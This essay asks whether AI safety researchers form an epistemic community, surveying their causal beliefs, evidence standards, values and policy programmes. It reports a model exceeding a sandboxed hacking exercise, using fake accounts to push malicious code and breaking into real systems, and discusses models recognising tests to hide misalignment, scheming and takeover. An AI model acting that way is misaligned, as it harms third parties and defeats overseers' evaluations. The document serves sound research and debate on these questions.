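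*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examined one causal claim in detail through interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, faster each time and eventually without human help.

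Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. Another fear, raised in 17 interviews, was that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but in the detailed results it appears in only six interviews.

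The main divide was between the leading AI companies and academia. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company staff regularly discussed these scenarios, encouraged by their leaders. Academics described a culture of scepticism, formed partly by decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

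Field and colleagues attribute the divide partly to experience, since people inside the companies had watched earlier predictions of failure prove wrong. Interviewees also mentioned that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. All three explanations could be true. The team invited 182 people, but the sample is small, and rapid progress in AI since 2025 has probably weakened some of the academics' doubts. Still, the study suggests that where people work affects which mechanism they find credible, which would be a problem for a community that includes both groups.

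### What has shifted since

Well-known researchers now describe the danger as close. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that figure "ridiculously high". These statements concern probability and timing, so they don't show that the three researchers agree about causes.

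The mechanisms have changed too. The 2020 survey had no separate category for AI-enabled human takeover, but attendees at the 2026 Summit wanted to work on that risk more than any other. Automated AI research has also become part of the standard account of how humans might lose control. According to Fortune (2026), a central concern among researchers at the leading companies is that AI systems might help design their successors while having goals their developers did not intend. The mismatch might not show until the systems had more autonomy, and by then they might be improving faster than people could manage alone.

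Some newer scenarios do not fit neatly into one threat model. In an essay that Axios reported on, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. This scenario begins as a loss of control over individual agents and could end as gradual disempowerment, without any single system taking over the world. Richard Ngo had already told McLean that he expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

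Researchers also describe many different catastrophes. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and a planet covered in paper-clip factories. AI systems acting against human interests could cause any of these, and keeping those systems under control would help in each case, so the variety matters less than it seems to. A more important difference is whether the danger comes from AI that disobeys people or from people using obedient AI to do harm. Franzen, a journalist, says he worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill others, so he treats the two as rival concerns. The Summit attendees mostly seem to take both seriously.

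### Parameters or models

Under Haas's test of shared variables and equations, people who use the same causal steps but give them different values disagree only about parameters. Climate scientists, for example, have long disagreed about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. People who include different steps, or link them differently, disagree about the model itself.

Simple arithmetic shows how far a disagreement about parameters can go. The probability of misaligned takeover is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

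$$P(\text{takeover}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Someone who gives every step a 55% probability gets a total of about 5%, and someone who gives every step 99% gets about 95%. Those totals match the lowest and highest answers at the Summit, so people with the same model could produce the whole range. This doesn't show that the attendees shared a model, but the split over resources gives the idea some support. People who believe that alignment takes time should worry more about it if they expect AGI soon, and the attendees who expected AGI sooner did want more work on misaligned takeover.

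Other disagreements are harder to treat as different values for the same parameters. Someone who thinks training mostly gives models the intended goals, and that further work could fix the remaining problems, disagrees about what training does with Yudkowsky, who expects current methods to fail. Turner's objection was of this kind too, since he thought the usual reasons for expecting misaligned takeover no longer applied. These people can't settle their dispute by exchanging estimates for each step, because they disagree about how one step leads to the next.

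Safety researchers disagree more with outsiders than with one another, so they look much more united when compared with outsiders. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into the factual and causal claims behind them. It compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers existential-risk arguments untestable and contradictory, and finds that they disagree partly about what counts as evidence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) similarly suggests that differences of method explain some of the disagreement between researchers who prioritise avoiding an AI takeover and those who don't.

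Researchers in the field do seem to share a few causal beliefs. Most accept that very capable AI could escape human control, that an off switch is not a sufficient safeguard, and that a small group could use AI to entrench its power. Many also think that automating AI research would make the other dangers worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, goes a little further and asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. But its evidence is largely a joint statement and personal estimates, such as the 10–25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives of something going catastrophically wrong. That estimate does not specify a mechanism.

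The field therefore meets the criterion only in part. Its members broadly agree on which mechanisms of catastrophe are possible. They disagree about which matter most, but much of that disagreement could come from different timelines and different judgements about which are neglected. They are most deeply divided over how hard alignment is. That division extends to remedies, which Haas's criterion also covers, with some researchers wanting to halt development and others wanting AI to do much of the alignment work.

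## Whether they share standards of evidence

AI safety researchers disagree most deeply about how hard alignment is. If they agreed on what evidence would settle that question, more research could bring their views together, as Haas expected in an epistemic community. His criterion of shared notions of validity therefore matters a lot for researchers who share only some causal beliefs.

### Five kinds of support

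The field's oldest kind of support is conceptual argument, in which researchers reason from general claims about goals and intelligence to how an advanced AI would behave. One example is the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power. Such arguments can address systems nobody has built yet, and MIRI's pessimism rests largely on them. Many academics distrust them. Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong lead some established researchers to think its users are both confident and ignorant.

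Forecasts turn arguments and trends into dates and probabilities. Funders of AI safety have relied on forecasts, but critics such as O'Donovan doubt that researchers can predict the future at all.

Experiments on current models appeal more to people who want data. For instance, a team might train a small model to have a hidden flaw and see whether the usual checks find it. But ambiguous behaviour is easy to over-interpret. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the failures of ape-language research 50 years ago. The paper takes the danger seriously but raises the concern that a small, close-knit group of concerned people had written most of the scheming papers.

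Tests measure what a model can do (capability) or what it tends to do (behaviour). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in the larger set that METR drew on had public solutions, which models had probably seen in training. Tests also stop being informative once models pass them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether a model could automate research.

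A safety case combines the other kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For one model, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) drew on patterns of use, experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of whether the model could keep secrets.

Medical researchers broadly agree that a randomised trial is stronger evidence than a doctor's impression. AI safety researchers have no comparable ranking of evidence. Those who trust conceptual argument can dismiss a current model's good behaviour as irrelevant to superintelligence, while those who trust experiments can reject conceptual arguments as speculation.

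### Why the evidence is hard to combine

Because the feared catastrophe hasn't happened, the field cannot learn which kind of evidence predicts it best.

Safety researchers also have to show that something will not happen, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls an "evidence-of-absence problem". If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After a thousand trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 0.3%. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use.

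That assumption fails if models can recognise tests. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, that an aligned model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and that a misaligned one would pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%:

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.023$$

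If a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model would pass a safety test 95% of the time, the meaning of a pass depends on how often a misaligned model would pass. A misaligned model that recognised the test and hid its misalignment might also pass 95% of the time, in which case the chance of misalignment would stay at 10% after a pass. Two evaluators who see the same pass can therefore disagree about how strongly it suggests that the model is aligned, because they disagree about whether a misaligned model would recognise the test.

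In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the models could have noticed that they were being tested.

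Results may not carry over to stronger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Researchers also disagree about whether to guard more against false claims of safety or false claims of danger. *Epistemic Norms* argues that the field should scrutinise every claim of safety as though it were false. The critics who compared research on scheming with research on ape language want more scrutiny of claims of danger. Both want rigour, but when the evidence is weak, the first approach leads researchers to doubt that a system is safe, and the second leads them to doubt that it is dangerous.

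### Forums and peer review

These differences matter more because researchers don't all send their work to the same reviewers. Many safety researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that joining the Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods. This duplication is the most concrete harm attributed to insularity, since outside reviewers might have recognised the older work.

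Researchers who publish without peer review usually defend the practice by saying that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also has other problems. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has had to condemn reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews. Mainstream researchers also post papers before review, so most people have already seen the important ones by the time a conference takes place.

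Speed is a good reason to post work early, but a weak reason never to submit it afterwards. Krueger found that non-academic safety researchers also gave as reasons that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. These reasons are signs of a closed group more than of a need to publish quickly.

The charge can be overstated. Leading machine-learning conferences accept many safety papers, though most have no traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The field seems to have two publishing cultures, one on forums and one at conferences. Forum readers respond quickly and in detail but often share the writer's premises, while conference reviewers are slower and may not share them.

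A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, readers should expect company research to understate the risks of AI, whereas the critics of scheming research expect that work to overstate them.

### A proposed code

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a written code for the field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It has eight principles:

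- register plans in advance and release code, data and models;
- report all results, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest;
- match the strength of each claim to the evidence;
- have an independent team try to break any major safety claim;
- maintain datasets and models so that others can use them;
- publish hostile reviews alongside the original work;
- keep a running register of what is uncertain;
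- label speculation as speculation.

(The paper is not quite settled on the last principle, which it elsewhere calls "decision relevance" and defines as stating what a result does and does not imply for a decision.)

The code's requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple list of uncertainties, while research used to justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles. A laboratory may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but a named committee must record the decision and set a date or condition for reviewing it. The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct and contest a claim, which is close to what Haas meant by criteria for accepting knowledge. It doesn't certify that any system is safe.

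Navaie also looked for existing habits of this kind in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers.

| What he looked for | Papers that had it |
|---|---|
| A serious discussion of limits or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Adequate transparency | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 |

Only the four papers on robustness or on deliberately attacking models reported worst-case results, and testing for the worst case is the subject of that work. None of the papers on training from human feedback or on interpretability reported any. Judging by this small sample, alignment researchers readily admit uncertainty but rarely have others check their work, and their habits vary by subfield.

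The zero is weaker evidence against AI safety research than it seems. A new paper can hardly cite a later replication of itself, although it could report an outside audit. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone. He had no comparison group, so the result may be true of machine learning in general, and he writes that independent replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research.

Researchers can share standards of evidence without a written code. Medical journals began to require the registration of clinical trials only in the 2000s, long after doctors had agreed on many other standards of evidence. The variation between subfields is better evidence against shared standards than the lack of a code, because it suggests that researchers who all say they work on alignment expect different things of a good paper.

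### METR and Anthropic judge the same evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the argument claim by claim. The argument adds up the risks from three kinds of misalignment: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones.

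$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

For each kind, *P* is the probability that it exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepted the formula but doubted its usefulness because nobody knows how to measure its terms. Anthropic made verbal arguments about the terms, claiming, for example, that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Together, its claims implied a "very low" risk, but it raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain.

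In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and if the methods would miss it, a reassuring result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

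Mowshowitz also agreed with "low", but for a different mix of reasons. He thought widespread misalignment would probably have become apparent by now. But he rejected the claim that Anthropic could probably limit the harm if it had missed such misalignment, because missing it would mean the company was badly wrong about its models.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that risk was low but doubted that the tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also agreed, giving weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, but found several supporting claims weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that models automating research posed very little risk. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey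 response as a "no", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but that later evidence about the model persuaded it to agree.

The exchanges between METR and AI developers arguably show shared standards, since groups with nothing in common about evidence couldn't work together in this way. METR and Anthropic consider the same things relevant, and their criticism has effects. METR expected Anthropic to revise its February 2026 report on automated research after METR's comments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a case of Claude breaking into real systems that its earlier search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part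 in a common assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

However, safety researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough, and Haas's criterion covers weighing claims as well as recognising relevant ones. The disagreement has had few consequences while everyone has judged the risk to be low. It will have more as models improve, because each stronger model will require assessors who rely on limited capability, but not those who rely on alignment training, to raise their risk estimates. In an early sign of this, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

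Experts outside this small circle can't fully take part because they can't see all the evidence. The October reviewers saw examples that were missing from the public report, and these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently.

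METR's agreement with Anthropic may also partly reflect personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. The severity of METR's criticism makes it less likely that friendship determined its conclusions, but an outsider cannot rule out a milder influence.

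### Would they withdraw?

To apply Haas's rule that members withdraw when anomalies undermine their causal beliefs, one needs to know which findings would count as anomalies.

Anthropic accepts that if its present models turned out to have strong covert abilities, many of the other claims in its August report would fail. Mowshowitz would be more reassured by a company that coped with dangers it had not specifically prepared for, because prepared answers to eight listed dangers show little about how the company would handle a ninth.

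Such conditions are much harder to find for the beliefs that divide the field. Yudkowsky's central claim concerns superintelligence, so good behaviour by a weaker system doesn't contradict it. Optimists can also protect their view, by blaming a bad incident on the test's setup. Anthropic did this in a letter to Congress, which described several of Claude's break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked the letter back, according to a critic whose list of complaints is reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

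People have nonetheless changed their positions publicly in both directions. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" was also towards greater concern. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) linked it to recent security incidents. In the other direction, Alex Turner co-wrote a 2021 paper proving that optimal agents tend to seek power in many environments, but by the time McLean interviewed him, he no longer accepted the usual reasons for expecting a misaligned takeover. METR's change of verdict in May was a smaller move towards reassurance.

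So at least some researchers respond to evidence, which is part of what Haas's rule is meant to detect, but none of them withdrew. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cited real incidents when he moved to METR, though he did not describe this as a change of mind. Someone who becomes less worried also has a reason to stay, if only to argue against rules that now seem unnecessary. People who stopped believing in the danger and quietly moved to other work would satisfy Haas's rule, but they leave few public records.

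## Whether they share values

Haas's criterion of principled beliefs requires that members share the values that give them a reason to act. How people respond to news about AI depends partly on why they took up the subject. A researcher who wants to protect her children might relax if the danger were delayed until the next century, while one who counts every future generation equally would not. For AI safety researchers, the obvious candidate for a source of shared values is effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

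### Effective altruism and longtermism

Campos and Schiff write that Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011 and that the movement is rooted in utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being. Effective altruists judge a grant or a career by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. A student who accepts this reasoning might choose AI safety, where few people work, over medicine, where someone about as good would take her place.

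Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be far more of them, and that people today can affect whether they exist and how well they live. If this is right, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than curing a common disease.

Effective altruists played a large part in building the field. When it began, it had no degree courses or credentials, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence. Campos and Schiff describe how Open Philanthropy's grants paid for conferences, fellowships and training. One programme, SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from critics of the movement, who say its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from the harms AI already does.

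But many effective altruists are not longtermists. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though respondents expected more than 40% to agree. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk. Some readers replied that the most engaged effective altruists do put longtermist causes first. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, answered that the two sides had probably measured engagement differently. If the survey is roughly right, the movement's largest funder was more longtermist than its ordinary members, and people who came to AI safety through effective altruism may not have come out of concern for the far future.

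### Other motives

People can worry about AI without being longtermists. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, the expected number of deaths is about 800 million, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone unborn. Paul Christiano appealed to concern for people alive today when he announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. According to Chivers, he warned that "most people could die."

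Professional duty seems to motivate others. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Such public statements are imperfect evidence of motive because people choose arguments they expect to persuade others.

The summit attendees who wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover presumably care about self-government as well as survival, since a lasting dictatorship could leave everyone alive. One of them expected national security agencies to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism, but considered the same agencies a more likely source of an authoritarian state. Another recommended information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as ways to prevent a takeover. Both cared about security, but they would probably disagree about how much power to give the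 agencies that provide it.

Religious conviction is easier to find among the field's potential allies. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo wrote of a duty "to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) treats his view as one form of humanism and argues for another that would accept some technological changes to the species. A Catholic and a utilitarian could both support a law against dangerous AI, but for different reasons.

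Curiosity and ambition also matter. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that alignment researchers scored well above the general population on openness, a trait that includes interest in ideas. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and interpreting their internal workings. The survey team, from AE Studio, guessed that this was partly because progress in these areas is tangible, measurable and prestigious. The team had an interest in this explanation, since AE Studio favours neglected approaches that most respondents found less promising.

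### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

The same project produced the most detailed evidence on researchers' values. About 125 alignment researchers answered its survey, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation. The survey included standard psychological questionnaires, one of which scores people's moral outlook on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The team gave the effective altruists much the same survey.

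| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | About 250 |
| Men for each woman | About 9 | About 2 |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Self-described conservatives | 4 people | 2 people |
| Traditionalism | Low | Low |
| Compassion | High | Significantly higher |
| Liberty | Widely spread, and significantly higher | Widely spread |

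Alignment researchers resemble one another in caring about suffering and giving little weight to tradition, but they differ a lot in how much they value liberty. About two-thirds of those surveyed supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and a researcher's liberty score was the best single predictor in the questionnaires of their view of a pause.

Respondents sometimes misjudged their colleagues' values. They overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence by a factor of about two and a half, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and collaboration. They also wrongly expected most colleagues to see advancing AI and aligning it as incompatible goals.

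The survey has serious limits. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible respondent. Of the 93 donations, 37 went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme. One respondent, Kai Williams, explained that people at the camp had promoted the survey while the camp's funding was in doubt, and that he wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. He found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of the rest. The two-thirds figure therefore probably overstates support among established researchers, though a majority of them still seem to support a pause.

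The answers are also more than two years old, and the survey of researchers left out the policy specialists who have since become a larger part of the field. A more basic problem is that a questionnaire about compassion or liberty measures temperament, not views about what society owes to future generations or what would count as a catastrophe. The team found that both groups were unusually willing to wait for a larger sum of money, but patience about one's own money is weak evidence of concern for people who don't exist yet.

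CaML polled forum readers about values more directly in 2026. Of those who voted, 89% wanted developers to give AI systems compassion as well as traits such as honesty. Voters disagreed most about whether AI safety neglects the suffering of animals and other non-humans. This was partly because some judged the field against the amount of suffering at stake, and others against how little attention most people give it.

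CaML also asked whether extra effort should go to preventing astronomical amounts of suffering rather than existential catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to +5, the readers leaned against (−1.2) and CaML's panel of researchers leaned in favour (+1.2). The panel's make-up is unusual, so its average is weak evidence about the field, but the answers show that compassionate people can still disagree about whose suffering matters and whether survival comes first.

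### Whether worthy successors would be a catastrophe

Some people in AI would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", according to Vox.

People who hold this view are now called AI successionists. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, has organised symposia on how to build a "worthy successor". In a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines such a successor as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and argues that people should let AI carry the flame if it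 could do so further and have more valuable experiences.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as seeing nothing "sacred about human DNA". But *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an essay critical of his work, notes that he denies hoping for human extinction, and concludes that he is making a mistake rather than trying to get people killed.

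It is unclear how common successionism is. Vox says it is not a fringe view, and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium in New York in September 2025. One researcher from a major AI company said there that he would accept human extinction, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. But attendance doesn't show agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief but that they are in influential positions, which fits the evidence better than Vox's claim.

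Most successionists are not AI safety researchers, but the field shares some of their transhumanist roots. Campos and Schiff recount that MIRI first set out to speed up the creation of human-level AI. A milder form of the dispute continues among the field's leaders. At the 2026 summit, one attendee distinguished losing control from deliberately empowering a successor species that kept many human values. The attendee who did not count a future shaped by human preferences as disempowerment held this view even if that future had no humans as they exist today.

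Some attendees want human values to last, while others want humans to stay in charge. Permanent human control requires AI that always accepts correction and shutdown, but people who could accept a worthy AI successor need those safeguards only until there is good reason to trust the AI's values. Since nobody yet knows how to verify an AI's values, both groups should want the safeguards now.

The dispute could still weaken the field's influence. In a summary of an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, Zershaaneh Qureshi warns that safety policy is hard to advance if prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control. If a legislator asks what AI safety is supposed to protect, one expert could answer "people" and another "what people care about."

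### Future people and the price of safety

Philosophers disagree about whether and why extinction would be bad. Some think that depends entirely on how it happens, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad. Others think extinction would also be bad because of the lives and achievements it would prevent. A few think it might be an improvement, for instance because it would end suffering.

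These views can lead to different policies. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would delay medical advances that could have saved 20 million lives. Someone who counted only the roughly eight billion people alive today would favour the pause if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who also counted 800 billion future people would favour it if the reduction were more than about 0.0025 points.

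If the pause reduced the risk by a full percentage point, both would want it. People who think the danger is as large as most summit attendees did may well believe a pause could do that. They can therefore often agree on policy without settling how much future people count. That question matters more as estimates of the risk fall.

Some people reject this kind of trade-off altogether. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), from Imagining the Digital Future, predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence in roughly five years and calls for a ban on more powerful systems. If preventing extinction overrides everything else, no amount of growth or freedom can justify raising the risk. Taken literally, this would forbid almost any useful technology with a tiny risk of extinction, so most people who say it probably mean only that the present risk is far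 too high.

Effective accelerationists are at the opposite extreme and want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Their founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox. Alignment researchers mostly fall between these positions. In the 2024 survey, most of them wanted a slowdown, but they generally disagreed that everyone should avoid alignment research that might also make AI more capable.

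### Whether "preventing catastrophe" is specific enough

Nearly all AI safety researchers, like nearly everyone else, would agree that preventing an AI catastrophe serves human welfare. Marc Andreessen, who dismisses arguments about existential risk from AI, presumably agrees too, and he disagrees with the field mainly about facts. Because both sides hold this belief, it can't explain why only one of them works on AI safety.

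Haas described principled beliefs in general terms. He wrote that members' shared interests rest on "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment", which is about as general as the goal of preventing catastrophe. If that were the whole requirement, AI safety researchers would easily meet it.

Haas's examples suggest a higher standard. The natural scientists who sided with ecologists over Mediterranean pollution presumably thought pollution was bad, but he did not count them as members of the ecologists' epistemic community, partly because they did not share all of its values. He also did not count a whole profession as an epistemic community just because its members followed a common ethical code. He expected a community's ethics to come from its approach to the problem, and its members to choose work and associates that reflected those ethics.

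A more specific shared value might be that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe deserves priority over faster progress and over most other uses of a researcher's career. Accelerationists would reject this, as would many AI ethics researchers, who put present harms first. People who have spent their careers on AI safety, sometimes for less money than they could earn elsewhere, have shown some commitment to it. They can share this value whether their ultimate reason is longtermism, concern for people alive today or religious faith. If this is the value required, the field probably meets the criterion, although support for putting risk reduction ahead of faster progress is weaker, especially among published researchers.

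Haas also thought members shared aversions, including a reluctance to support policies based on explanations they did not accept. AI safety researchers are divided on this. Some would try to slow AI down by joining campaigns against data centres or job losses, while others think it wrong to use arguments they don't believe.

He also expected shared values to help experts resist pressure to tailor their advice to politicians' preferences or their own careers. Coxon, for example, put conscience before his job when he resigned from an AI developer because he feared a catastrophe. But in the same week that his warning spread, Christiano acted on a similar fear by joining a safety team connected to another AI company.

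## Whether they share a policy programme

Coxon and Christiano drew opposite practical conclusions from similar fears. The wider field is similarly divided among at least three policy programmes, each based on a different belief about what would prevent a catastrophe. This division counts against the researchers on Haas's last criterion, the policy enterprise, if the criterion requires one agreed policy, but not if it requires only common practices.

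### Treaty, safeguards or lead

MIRI and PauseAI want governments to sign a treaty halting the development of more dangerous AI. Under the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at MIRI, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties would not trust one another. The halt would last until developers could proceed without risking catastrophe.

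Supporters of this programme believe that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that nobody will learn in the time a race allows. They disagree about which systems to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to prevent premature superintelligence, whereas Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to AGI as well and build other kinds of AI instead. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 is not enough and that the driver has to stop, because the edge isn't visible.

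Responsible scaling means continuing to develop AI while tying each step in capability to stated safeguards. METR helped devise the approach in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a version. For example, a company might promise to hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has protected the model against theft and misuse.

People who favour this approach believe that the size of the risk depends mainly on how developers build AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a careful company can lead its competitors to become more careful too. As evidence, he says that he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He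 considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely.

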